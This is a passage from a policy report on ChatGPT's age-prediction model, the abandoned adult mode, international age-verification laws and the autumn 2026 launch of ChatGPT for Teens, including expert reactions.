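| The model predicts an adult, and the user passes a selfie check | 1% | 6% |

Requiring more than a prediction halves the 15-year-old's chance but barely changes the 17-year-old's, because the selfie software is so poor at judging ages near 18. A safety margin or a compulsory ID would help much more at that age. The third rule is far stricter than the others, but it would also shut out adults whom the model had wrongly flagged as minors, even after they proved their age.

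Verification has a practical advantage that the table leaves out. Under the first rule, minors whom the model misses only have to find a switch in the settings. With verification, they would have to send Persona a live selfie, and many would presumably give up.

### The case for adult mode

Altman defended the plan mainly by appealing to adults' autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society restricts R-rated films to adults. He promised that the company would still refuse content that harmed others and respond appropriately to people in a mental-health crisis. The comparison is reasonable for erotic fiction but fits less well when a chatbot remembers the user's name and replies, which is what worried OpenAI's advisers.

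Many adults were interested in intimacy with chatbots. About one American adult in five had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to research from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Nolan cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use. She also cites the investment firm Ark Invest's estimate that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many people wanted erotica from ChatGPT.

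Rivals were already serving that demand. In 2025 xAI gave Grok a companion mode whose characters included Ani, a highly sexualized anime figure, and Character.AI and Replika had built their businesses on companionship. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep its own users while winning others from such specialized services. OpenAI had already angered some users in August 2025 by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. They complained of losing friendships and romantic relationships with the old model, and nearly 6,000 people signed a petition to keep it.

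Safety is also an argument for letting a large company offer erotica. Axios quotes a forecast that "less corporatized, more entrepreneurial players" would fill the gap if OpenAI and its main competitors stayed away. Smaller firms may check ages less carefully, and a teenager whom ChatGPT refuses can go to one of them. A well-guarded adult mode would then be safer than none, if it drew users away from riskier services instead of introducing new people to erotica. No evidence from OpenAI or its critics settles which would have happened.

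### The reasons for stopping

All eight members of OpenAI's expert council opposed the plan for adult mode when the company briefed them in January, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder and Engadget. This was before the public delays of 2026. The members warned that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot.

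The council could only advise, and OpenAI had told its members that it intended to go ahead anyway. A better age check could reduce the number of minors who got in, but it would not address the members' other objection, because lonely adults could still become dependent on the chatbot.

Some employees shared the council's concerns. They worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that displaced real relationships. Others asked how the project served OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue was one reason he left, saying "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family".

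OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual content, and teaching them to produce it reliably proved harder than the company expected. According to The Next Web, models trained on data that included sexual material also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Decoder adds that OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent. A filter for such scenes has to determine how old the characters are and whether they consent, and a story can leave both unclear or change them partway through.

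Some investors questioned endangering OpenAI's reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. They seem to have been less convinced of its value than Altman, who had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder. TechSpot connects their worry to the bans and legal threats that xAI had faced over Grok. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing and had just named the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business.

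OpenAI said it shelved adult mode because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and users' attachment to AI, and because it wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on core tools such as coding assistants, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The first reason is close to what the council had said in January. The second is easier to check, because OpenAI closed its video app Sora the same week. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes both decisions as part of a turn towards business customers, who could provide more predictable revenue.

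### How much the age model explains

The age model explains the first delay well, since Simo said outright that adult mode had to wait for it.

The reported miss rate is a weaker explanation for what happened in March. It was a serious problem if a prediction alone could unlock erotica, but Persona was already checking adults wrongly flagged as minors, and OpenAI could have required the same check, with an ID, from everyone who wanted adult mode. This would have annoyed some customers and excluded adults without documents, but it would not have required a better model.

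Even a perfect age check would not have resolved most of the other objections. Adults could still have become dependent on the chatbot, the models could still have written illegal scenes, and the revenue might still have been small. OpenAI's shutdown of Sora suggests that the company was cutting consumer projects for business reasons that had little to do with age.

The system's failure to identify some minors probably mattered most in how investors weighed the feature's risks against its income. If a newspaper had found 14-year-olds using ChatGPT's erotic mode, the harm to OpenAI's reputation and its position in court could have far exceeded any income from the feature. The company was willing to overrule its council in January but unwilling to continue by late March. The main changes reported between those dates were the investors' doubts, the outcry over Grok and OpenAI's narrower business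 strategy. The error rate made all three harder to dismiss, but it was probably not decisive by itself.

### Protecting minors and unlocking content

The same error rate has different consequences depending on what OpenAI uses the prediction for. Suppose the model misses 12 of 100 minors who have claimed to be adults. If OpenAI uses the prediction only to add protection, 88 move to teen settings and the other 12 keep the version of ChatGPT they already had. If OpenAI uses it to unlock erotica, the model's mistake gives those 12 access that none of the 100 had before.

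The right threshold differs too. Let *r* be how many times worse it is to treat a minor as an adult than to treat an adult as a minor. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, OpenAI should treat a user as an adult only if the estimated probability that they are a minor is below:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

Suppose *r* is 4 for ordinary teen settings, because an adult wrongly given them loses something useful and a missed minor faces a moderate risk. The threshold is then 20%. For erotica, suppose *r* is 99, because an adult denied it loses only a feature they never had and can still verify their age. The threshold is then 1%. An account with a 10% chance of belonging to a minor should therefore get the ordinary adult version but not erotica. People will disagree about these values of *r*, which are judgements about harm, but few would use the same value for both.

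OpenAI could therefore have kept one model and applied a much stricter threshold to adult mode. In the earlier bell-curve example, cutting the miss rate to 1% meant wrongly flagging 31% of adults, who would have needed Persona to get erotica. A million minors would still have qualified without it. Verifying everyone who asked for adult mode would then have been simpler and safer.

Teenagers would also have had a new reason to try to pass as adults. The reported miss rate dates from before adult mode existed, when passing as an adult had fewer benefits. If an adult prediction had unlocked erotica, some teenagers would have avoided mentioning school or borrowed a parent's account. The miss rate among those who most wanted access could have been much higher than the average. The council's warning that minors would find a way in was about this kind of behaviour, which a test on ordinary accounts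 would not measure.

The distinction between using age prediction to protect minors and using it to unlock adult content is less secure than it looks, because OpenAI can also change what the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT allows. In December 2025, it added safeguards against sexualized text for users it didn't know to be minors. If it instead loosened the limits for all presumed adults because it relied on age prediction to identify minors, those mistaken for adults would have less protection than before age prediction, even though OpenAI had never launched adult mode.

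## Laws that require online services to check age

For about 25 years, most online services asked users for a birth date and accepted the answer. This practice owes much to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law in force since April 2000. COPPA requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to any other service that has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A general service that asked for a birth date and turned away users who said they were under 13 could ordinarily rely on the answers, even if some were false.

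European data protection law went slightly further in 2018. It requires "reasonable efforts" to confirm a parent's consent when a child is too young to consent, but it sets no method for identifying children. Newer laws are stricter, because legislators and regulators now ask whether a check works. The table lists the main ones by start date. Its last column is an interpretation of each text, since hardly any regulator or court has ruled on a system like OpenAI's.

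| Law | Main duty | Start date | Does it reach a general chatbot? | Is behavioural prediction enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | Parental consent for known under-13s | April 2000 | Yes, for users it knows are under 13 | It requires no age check |
| Italian order on ChatGPT | Keep out under-13s, and under-18s without parental consent | By 30 September 2023 | ChatGPT only | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | "Highly effective" checks for pornography and some other harmful material | Children's duties: 25 July 2025 | Partly, depending on its features | Doubtful for pornography, useful for search |
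| Australian minimum-age law | Reasonable steps to stop under-16s holding social media accounts | 10 December 2025 | Not normally | As one layer among several |
| Australian age-restricted material codes | Limit under-18s' access to sexual and other harmful material | 27 December 2025 and 9 March 2026 | Yes | Possibly |
| California SB 243 | Safeguards for users the operator knows are minors | 1 January 2026 | Probably | It requires no age check |
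| State app-store laws (US) | Stores check ages and tell app developers | Mostly set for 2026 | Yes, as an app | No, the store must do the check |
| Brazil's children's law | Reliable checks for adult material, with no self-declaration | 17 March 2026 | Probably | Doubtful for adult material |
| EU Digital Services Act, extra duties for ChatGPT | Assess and reduce risks to minors | End of December 2026 | Yes | Possibly |
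| California AB 1043 | Devices send apps the user's age bracket | 1 January 2027 | Yes, as an app | Only if it gives strong evidence that the bracket is wrong |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Age verification for every chatbot account | None | Yes | Probably not |

### Britain's "highly effective" standard

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It requires services that allow pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use age checks that are "highly effective" at establishing whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the regulator, says a method must be accurate in tests, hold up in real conditions when users try to trick it, give consistent results and treat different groups fairly. Ofcom has set no minimum accuracy rate.

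In its January 2025 guidance, Ofcom accepts facial age estimation, credit-card checks and photo ID matched to a face, among other methods, and rejects self-declaration. The list doesn't include prediction from a person's behaviour on a service, but it is open-ended and includes one form of inference, estimating age from the other services where a person has used their email address. OpenAI could argue that its model belongs in the same category, but it would need to show Ofcom the error rates it has kept private. A model that misses 12% of minors would be hard to present as highly effective. So would a selfie check with no buffer above 18, since Persona's software passed about half of the 17-year-olds in the Australian trial.

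Much of the Act may not apply to ChatGPT. Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom says a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the bot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so the rules for search services probably cover that function. Those rules don't require a highly effective age check. Under Ofcom's code, a large general search service should filter the most harmful results for users it believes to be children, and age prediction is a natural way to decide which users those are.

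Britain's Online Safety Act might not have required age checks for adult mode, because the Act's pornography rules exclude content that consists only of text, and OpenAI had planned to offer only text. After the Grok controversy, the government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but written erotica for adults is generally legal.

British data protection law applies more broadly, to any service that handles children's data. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Reddit £14.47 million over its use of children's data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the failings included weak age assurance and that the decision is under appeal. If the fine is upheld, it will show that the regulator can punish a general service for not knowing which of its users are children,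 even where no statute requires a specific age check.

### The Paxton ruling and the American laws

American legislators had long faced a constitutional obstacle to requiring age checks online. In 2004 the Supreme Court upheld a block on a federal law against online material harmful to minors, partly because filters on home computers would restrict adults less than age checks. Texas later passed a law covering websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must check each visitor's age using a digital or government ID, or records such as mortgage or employment records.

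The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025. The justices disagreed mainly about how strictly to review it. *Strict scrutiny* requires a state to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its purpose, and few laws survive it. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires only that the law serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, that an age limit implies some proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the law burdens adults directly, because they must identify themselves to see speech they have a right to see.

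ChatGPT is far below the one-third threshold, so the Texas law does not apply to it. The reasoning in *Paxton* also does not extend easily to a law for all chatbots, because the case concerned material that states may deny to minors. Most of what ChatGPT writes, such as help with chemistry, is speech that a 15-year-old has a right to receive. Requiring ID for all of it would burden far more protected speech than the Texas law does.

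The app-store laws have already tested that limit. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check the age of account holders, obtain a parent's consent for minors' downloads and pass the age group to developers. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. He applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. Texas appealed. These laws apply to OpenAI because it develops an app. Where one is in force, OpenAI receives users' age groups without having to predict them, but only for people who use the app.

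California took a different course with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, the day he vetoed the stricter bill that led to the ballot measure. SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT mostly for such work, but many also confide in it, so the definition probably covers it. An operator must have a protocol for suicidal users of any age. For users it *knows* are minors, it must also disclose that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

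SB 243 does not require services to find out which users are minors. AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly fills that gap. Whoever sets up a phone or computer for a child will enter the child's age, and the operating system will send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. The law does not require proof of age. In effect, California has moved the self-reported birth date from the service to the device, where a parent is more likely to enter it. This should work well when a parent sets up a nine-year-old's first tablet, but poorly when a 16-year-old sets up his own phone. California added another chatbot law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026.

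US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after Matthew Raine testified to the Senate. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot company to verify the age of each account holder. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their users complied. A typed birth date would not count, but companies could use a government ID or another commercially reasonable method that reliably establishes whether someone is an adult. OpenAI might argue that a good enough model qualifies, but the bill requires a check on each user, and its sponsors clearly did not have background estimates in mind. The bill would therefore remove the main advantage of age prediction, which is that most adults never face a check.

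### Australia and Brazil

Australia's minimum-age law for social media, the best-known in the world, has little bearing on ChatGPT. Since 10 December 2025, platforms that have social interaction between users as a significant purpose must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Someone talking to a chatbot is not interacting with another user, and the regulator, eSafety, did not include ChatGPT among the platforms it initially named.

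Under eSafety's guidance, a platform may not rely on self-declaration alone, but it may infer age from behaviour and ask for stronger evidence when the result is unclear. It may not make a government ID the only option. TechRepublic reported that Meta had blocked more than 750,000 under-16s' accounts in Australia by August 2026. Like Meta's earlier figures, this one does not include an error rate.

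Chatbots come under a separate set of Australian industry codes, which are meant to keep under-18s from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. The code for search engines took effect on 27 December 2025, and the codes for most other services, including AI chatbots, on 9 March 2026. The search engine code lists AI age estimation based on user data among the methods a company may use. Of the laws outside the United States, the Australian codes come closest to accepting OpenAI's age prediction, although a company must still choose a method suited to the risk.

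Brazil's law, known as the ECA Digital, took effect on 17 March 2026. It covers any digital product aimed at minors or likely to attract them, which almost certainly includes ChatGPT. Providers of material unsuitable for under-18s must verify age reliably and may not rely on self-declaration. The law makes no exception for text, so adult mode would probably have needed a reliable age check in Brazil even if it needed none in Britain. For ordinary conversations, the law requires protection suited to the user's age, which age prediction could help provide.

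### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data just to find out whether someone is a minor. In guidelines of 14 July 2025, the European Commission explained how it reconciles these two provisions. It expects age verification for pornography, gambling and other high-risk services, and accepts age estimation, which can include prediction, where the risks are lower. It does not consider self-declaration adequate in either case.

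On the same day, the Commission published a prototype of an age-verification app. A user proves their age to the app once, for instance with an identity document, and the app can then confirm to a website that they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. Vaishnavi J had recommended this kind of proof to OpenAI. OpenAI does not mention the app on its help page.

None of this clearly applied to ChatGPT, because the guidelines are for platforms on which users publish content to one another. Lawyers debated for months whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine instead, and on 31 August 2026 the Commission decided that it could. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, and designates it a Very Large Online Search Engine,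 a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million such users in the six months to March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

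OpenAI has four months from 31 August, until the end of December, to comply with the extra duties, so they had not yet begun in early December 2026. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while Euronews puts it at the end of November, which is only three months.

Every year, OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to minors and to users' mental well-being. It must do so again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and it must then reduce them. These duties do not include an age check as such, but the Act names age verification as one possible measure. If OpenAI revived adult mode in Europe, it would almost certainly have to assess these risks first. Age prediction could count as a way to reduce them, but the Commission would have to be satisfied that it works, and can investigate if it isn't satisfied.

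Under the designation, OpenAI will have to submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, which could produce evidence that journalists and campaigners have failed to get. An auditor who takes the protection of minors seriously would ask how many minors the model fails to identify. The public might still see little of this evidence, because the rules for researchers protect trade secrets.

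Results may also take years. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu on 31 May 2024 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). At the same pace, a case against OpenAI would end in August 2028. But Reddit began age checks in the EU on 24 June 2026, two months before its own designation, and restricted chat and personalized advertising for users it identified as 13 to 15.

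### Why age prediction came to the EU later

When OpenAI announced age prediction on 20 January 2026, it said that the EU would follow "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". In May, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still said that the model "will come to the EU soon".

OpenAI does not appear to have announced when age prediction launched in Europe. The Next Web reported that on 18 August the company began a worldwide rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, covering users predicted to be under 18, and expected to finish within two weeks. By late November, OpenAI's help page on age prediction made no exception for the EU. On the same page, OpenAI told users in Italy that a check with Persona would exempt them from prediction, which implies that the model was running there. The European launch therefore came after the May document and no later than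 November, most likely with ChatGPT for Teens in August.

OpenAI has never said which regional requirements held it up, but data protection law is the obvious candidate. A company needs a lawful basis to analyse the habits of everyone in the EU, and it must normally assess the privacy risks before profiling people on that scale. People can also object to some kinds of profiling. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in February 2025 that age assurance "must be the least intrusive possible", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted. A model that examines the topics of everyone's conversations may not meet that standard.

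But the text of the law can't fully explain the delay in the EU, because Britain kept nearly identical data protection rules after it left and OpenAI announced no delay there. The difference may be in who enforces the rules. OpenAI's European business is based in Dublin, so it answers first to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which can involve regulators in other member states. OpenAI may have spent the spring answering their questions, or it may have preferred to launch the model together with ChatGPT for Teens, but no public evidence establishes the reason.

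Figures reported in March suggest that about one in nine ChatGPT users worldwide were minors. If the share was the same in the EU, roughly 18 million minors there used ChatGPT each month. Those who had given their true age already had teen settings, but the delay left those who had claimed to be adults without them for at least three and a half months after American users got the model.

### Italy's own rule

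Italian users face stricter rules because their regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, acted first. Its April 2023 order to check ages applied only to OpenAI. No general Italian law required chatbots to check ages, and Italy's later rules on age checks for pornography sites do not cover ChatGPT.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the negotiations that followed. On 31 May 2023 OpenAI offered five ideas: an outside verification company, Italy's public digital identity system, artificial intelligence, a credit-card check combined with another method, and questions to confirm a parent's consent. It also complained that Europe had no common position. The Garante replied that it was up to OpenAI to choose, and that it had to do so by September. It is unclear whether the third idea was the origin of age prediction, because "artificial intelligence"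 could equally have meant software that estimates age from a face.

On 29 September, one day before the deadline, OpenAI chose Yoti. Users would be able to prove their age with Yoti's app, a selfie, or an ID matched to a selfie. OpenAI told the regulator that Yoti's selfie estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, and that OpenAI itself would receive no data from the checks. Persona has since taken over the checks.

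The Court of Rome decided the case over OpenAI's €15 million fine on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged violations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court annulled the November 2024 decision, which is separate from the April 2023 order. That probably explains why Italy's age check remained in place after the ruling. OpenAI says only that it verifies ages in some places "to comply with legal requirements" and does not name the Italian rule.

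OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time* says that a parent or guardian must complete the verification for Italian users aged 13 to 17. This suggests that the requirement stems from the Garante's 2023 order, which demanded parental consent for users under 18. Italy's 2025 artificial intelligence law fits less well, because it requires a parent's consent only for children under 14.

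Age prediction alone could not satisfy the order, because even a perfect estimate that someone is 16 would not show that a parent had agreed. The Italian check requires an adult to take part, though it is still imperfect evidence of consent, since the adult can prove their own age more easily than their relationship to the child. Elsewhere, OpenAI accepts the teenager's own statement that a parent has given permission.

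Under these laws, people who did nothing wrong can lose their accounts. In February 2026, Italian users had 60 days to verify their age (Kicevski, 2026, *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users' ages from their activity*). A 16-year-old who had always given his real age would be locked out if his parents ignored the request. In most other countries, he would keep his account with teen settings.

Other European regulators may find it hard to copy Italy. The Garante issued its order before OpenAI made an Irish company responsible for European users' data. Ireland's regulator now has the lead, so another national authority that tried to require age checks through data protection law would face the jurisdictional argument that defeated the fine. A national parliament could still pass a law requiring them.

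### When a prediction becomes knowledge

Under COPPA and SB 243, important duties depend on what a company knows about a user, so predicting age creates a legal risk that asking for a birth date does not. A company that has calculated a high probability that a user is a child will find it harder to claim it did not know than one that has recorded only a false birth date.

Whether a prediction counts as knowledge depends partly on how accurate it is. In the earlier example of users who had claimed to be adults, a flagged user had a 52% chance of being a minor if the model wrongly flagged 5% of adults, and an 85% chance if it wrongly flagged only 1%. A judge could reasonably decide that a company knew the user was a minor at 85% but only suspected it at 52%.

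OpenAI's own conduct would count against it in such an argument, because it restricts what flagged users can see. A lawyer for an injured teenager could say that if OpenAI was confident enough to restrict an account, it owed that user everything the law gives a known minor. OpenAI could answer that it restricts accounts because it is unsure of the user's age. Its rule of applying teen settings in cases of doubt supports that answer, since it restricts many users only as a precaution.

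The accounts the model does not flag may create more legal risk for OpenAI. If the model gave a 15-year-old a 45% chance of being under 18 and the threshold were 60%, OpenAI would treat him as an adult while holding a record that he might well be a child. A form that only asks for a birth date would not create that record. If he came to harm, his family would ask for the record, much as the Raines have relied on the 377 messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged.

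A flag from OpenAI's model does not by itself show that COPPA applies, because the model estimates whether a user is under 18 and COPPA protects children under 13. The law would pose a bigger problem for OpenAI if a child had written that she was ten and the company's software had processed that sentence to label the topic.

Under AB 1043, from January 2027, a developer that receives a user's age bracket from a device is deemed to have actual knowledge of it, on every platform where the person uses the app. The developer must treat the bracket as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing" information that the bracket is wrong. A score of 52% would fall far short of that standard, so if a teenager's phone reports that he is an adult, such a score would not oblige OpenAI to treat him as a minor, although the company could choose to. If the phone reports the bracket for a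 14-year-old, OpenAI is deemed to know that the user is a minor, whatever its model predicts.

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. PPC Land lists this among the advertising rules that matter to the newly designated services, but it is doubtful that the ban applies to ChatGPT, because it covers online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. The question has had little practical effect so far, because OpenAI shows no advertisements on accounts it predicts belong to minors, and its first European advertisements, in August 2026, were based on the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device.

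Laws that apply only when a company knows a user is a child can give companies a reason not to find out. A chatbot maker with no age model has fewer records than OpenAI that could show such knowledge and, under SB 243, possibly fewer duties. Under British law, only a service with highly effective age checks may conclude that children cannot use it, so a service gains nothing by not knowing its users' ages. The American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are trying to get a similar result in court by arguing that the company should have taken suitable steps to find out who was a child.

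### The dispute over mandatory checks

Children's safety campaigners argue that the alternatives to mandatory age checks fail. A child can enter a false birth date in seconds, and at ChatGPT's scale, a prediction model that misses one minor in eight leaves millions unprotected. Campaigners also distrust safeguards that a company can change in private. In October 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that outside auditors should rigorously test OpenAI's model, and that the company's swings between teen safety and erotica showed that self-regulation was not enough. It wanted American states to agree on a single approach, preferably through federal law.

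Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers helped bring the *Paxton* case, object that laws meant to identify children require all users to identify themselves. An adult who must show a passport before asking about an abortion, an illness or a violent husband may decide not to ask. A promise to delete the copy of the passport afterwards does not fully answer this objection, because people act on their fears about what might happen to their data, and the theft of 70,000 Discord users' IDs gave them good reason to be afraid.

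The NYU Stern Center shares part of this worry, even though it favours better checks. Heavy scrutiny gives OpenAI strong incentives to protect the data, but smaller companies may not have the same incentives. The Center pointed to Character.AI's privacy policy, which allowed the company to share users' data with advertising partners. If a law applied to every chatbot, careless companies would also receive identity documents, unless the law required a method that keeps the documents away from them.

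The other main objection is that age checks would wrongly exclude some adults. If ChatGPT had 140 million adult users in the EU and one in 50 had no accepted document or could not complete a check, a compulsory check for every account would shut out 2.8 million adults. Under age prediction, they would at worst get ChatGPT with teen settings. The harm from a failed check therefore depends on whether the law requires a service to restrict what those users can do or to block them entirely.

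Some users also get around compulsory checks. When Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, Proton VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. Some of these people were presumably adults who wanted privacy, so the figure does not measure how many children got around the checks. It also does not show that the checks failed, since they can stop many 11-year-olds even if most 17-year-olds know how to avoid them.

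OpenAI wants the law to accept age prediction. Its European blueprint asks for "risk-based" age estimation, a cautious default where age is uncertain, and a right of appeal. It also asks legislators to keep AI tools legally distinct from social media, which it describes as designed to capture attention. The company has an obvious interest in this, since the rules it proposes largely match its existing system. They include no minimum accuracy and no duty to publish error rates, so a competitor with a much worse model could also comply.

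The proposal still has merit for a service that teenagers may use. Most British and Texan checks restrict material that minors should not see at all, so they fail in their purpose when a child gets through, while an adult blocked by mistake loses access to only one website. ChatGPT is open to 13-year-olds and helps many of them with homework. A compulsory ID check there would place its full burden on adults to decide which version of the service each person gets. Prediction is more proportionate, provided that outsiders can see how often it fails. The case for a firm check is much stronger for erotica, or anything else that no minor should get. The EU's app suggests that such a check need not reveal who the adult is, though an adult without an identity document could still have trouble getting proof of age.

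## ChatGPT for Teens and the outside tests of autumn 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which made the age-prediction model's decisions matter more. Until then, a flagged account got limits on certain content. Now it also gets study tools, reminders to take a break and a chatbot that is supposed to sound less human. OpenAI automatically puts users in this version if they say they are between 13 and 17, or if the model estimates that they are under 18.

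According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT for Teens is not a separate app or AI model. It consists of settings and instructions for the existing model, along with classifiers and changes to the interface, which ChatGPT applies to a teenager's account. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that teenagers don't have to sign up again. TechRepublic reported on 24 August that availability of ChatGPT for Teens was still expanding. Some of the promised features arrived more than four weeks after the announcement.

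### What a flagged account gets

The study tools are meant to help teenagers work through their homework instead of copying an answer. Study mode, which OpenAI already offered, gives hints and asks questions. In August the company added a reminder that suggests Study mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. It also added "Study Hours", which lets the teenager or a linked parent choose a period during which new chats start in Study mode. The company also promoted interactive diagrams. On launch day, Common Sense Media found a mistake in one of OpenAI's examples, a diagram of the ideal gas law in which moving the sliders didn't change the other quantities as the law requires.

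OpenAI also tightened its rules on human-like talk. With under-18s, ChatGPT is supposed to avoid romantic talk, discourage emotional dependence, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. The updated Model Spec also rules out first-person sexual or violent role play, even when it isn't graphic. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. But teenagers can still choose a voice and make ChatGPT's tone warmer. Common Sense Media saw a tension between these options and the rules, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about itself.

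OpenAI said it would add eating disorders to the alerts it sends parents with linked accounts, which already covered suicide, self-harm and violence. The new alerts began on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement. Jonas told Engadget that full-time employees review everything the software flags before OpenAI contacts a parent, and that the company aims to do so within an hour.

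OpenAI promises on its age prediction help page that accounts in the under-18 version will show no ads. Common Sense Media checked free accounts registered to 13-year-olds and found none, although ChatGPT often recommended products with photos, prices and links to buy them. The group also noted that OpenAI makes this promise in help articles but not in its privacy policy or other legal documents, which makes it easier to withdraw. Teenagers can still see ads if the age model classifies them as adults.

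The new features also affect adults who are wrongly flagged as under 18. The algebra tutor in the earlier example could now get a homework reminder when she asks ChatGPT to solve a set of exercises. This is a minor irritation, but it might alert adults to the mistake when they would never have noticed the limits on violent role play.

### Accounts that change category

OpenAI updates its predictions over time, so an account long treated as an adult's can move into ChatGPT for Teens. The company needs to re-examine old accounts because many teenagers signed up before the model existed. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 18 in 2024, for example, would be 14 in 2026. Older accounts should also be easier to judge than new ones, since the model can compare how they are used during term time and holidays.

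OpenAI's help page says that an account can also leave ChatGPT for Teens if a verified birth date shows that the user has turned 18, or if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is an adult. OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines this. If a new prediction is enough, some wrongly flagged adults could get the full version back without submitting a selfie.

The risk is that minors could regain adult access too. Suppose a 16-year-old has claimed to be an adult, but the model flags him in May, largely because of his homework. In July he has no homework or school timetable. In the earlier worked example, losing those two clues cut the pupil's score from 67% to 14%. OpenAI could prevent such reversals by requiring much stronger evidence to release an account than to flag it, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

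### Reactions to the launch

Child-safety experts liked parts of the announcement but wanted proof that the features worked. Josh Golin of Fairplay, who the year before had opposed offering ChatGPT to minors, told Engadget that some of the changes looked like a step in the right direction "on paper". He doubted that OpenAI had enough staff to review every worrying chat properly, and asked how many chats it flagged each day, how many people checked them and how long they spent on each. OpenAI had given an ambitious target for its alerts but none of these figures.

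Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media had reason to doubt the one-hour target. When his group tested the earlier alerts in November 2025, some never came. The alerts that arrived took at least 24 hours, and some took more than 48. He also pointed out that teenagers in different countries talk about distress differently, so reviewers need to understand more than the words.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the eating-disorder alerts. One of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the child's weight. Fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever being treated for it. She accepted that some parents are unhelpful or part of the problem. Golin would have tested the alerts on a small group first to see whether they left teenagers better off.

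All three experts saw the need to link accounts as a weakness. OpenAI didn't tell Engadget what it would do if it flagged an unlinked teenager's chats about an eating disorder.

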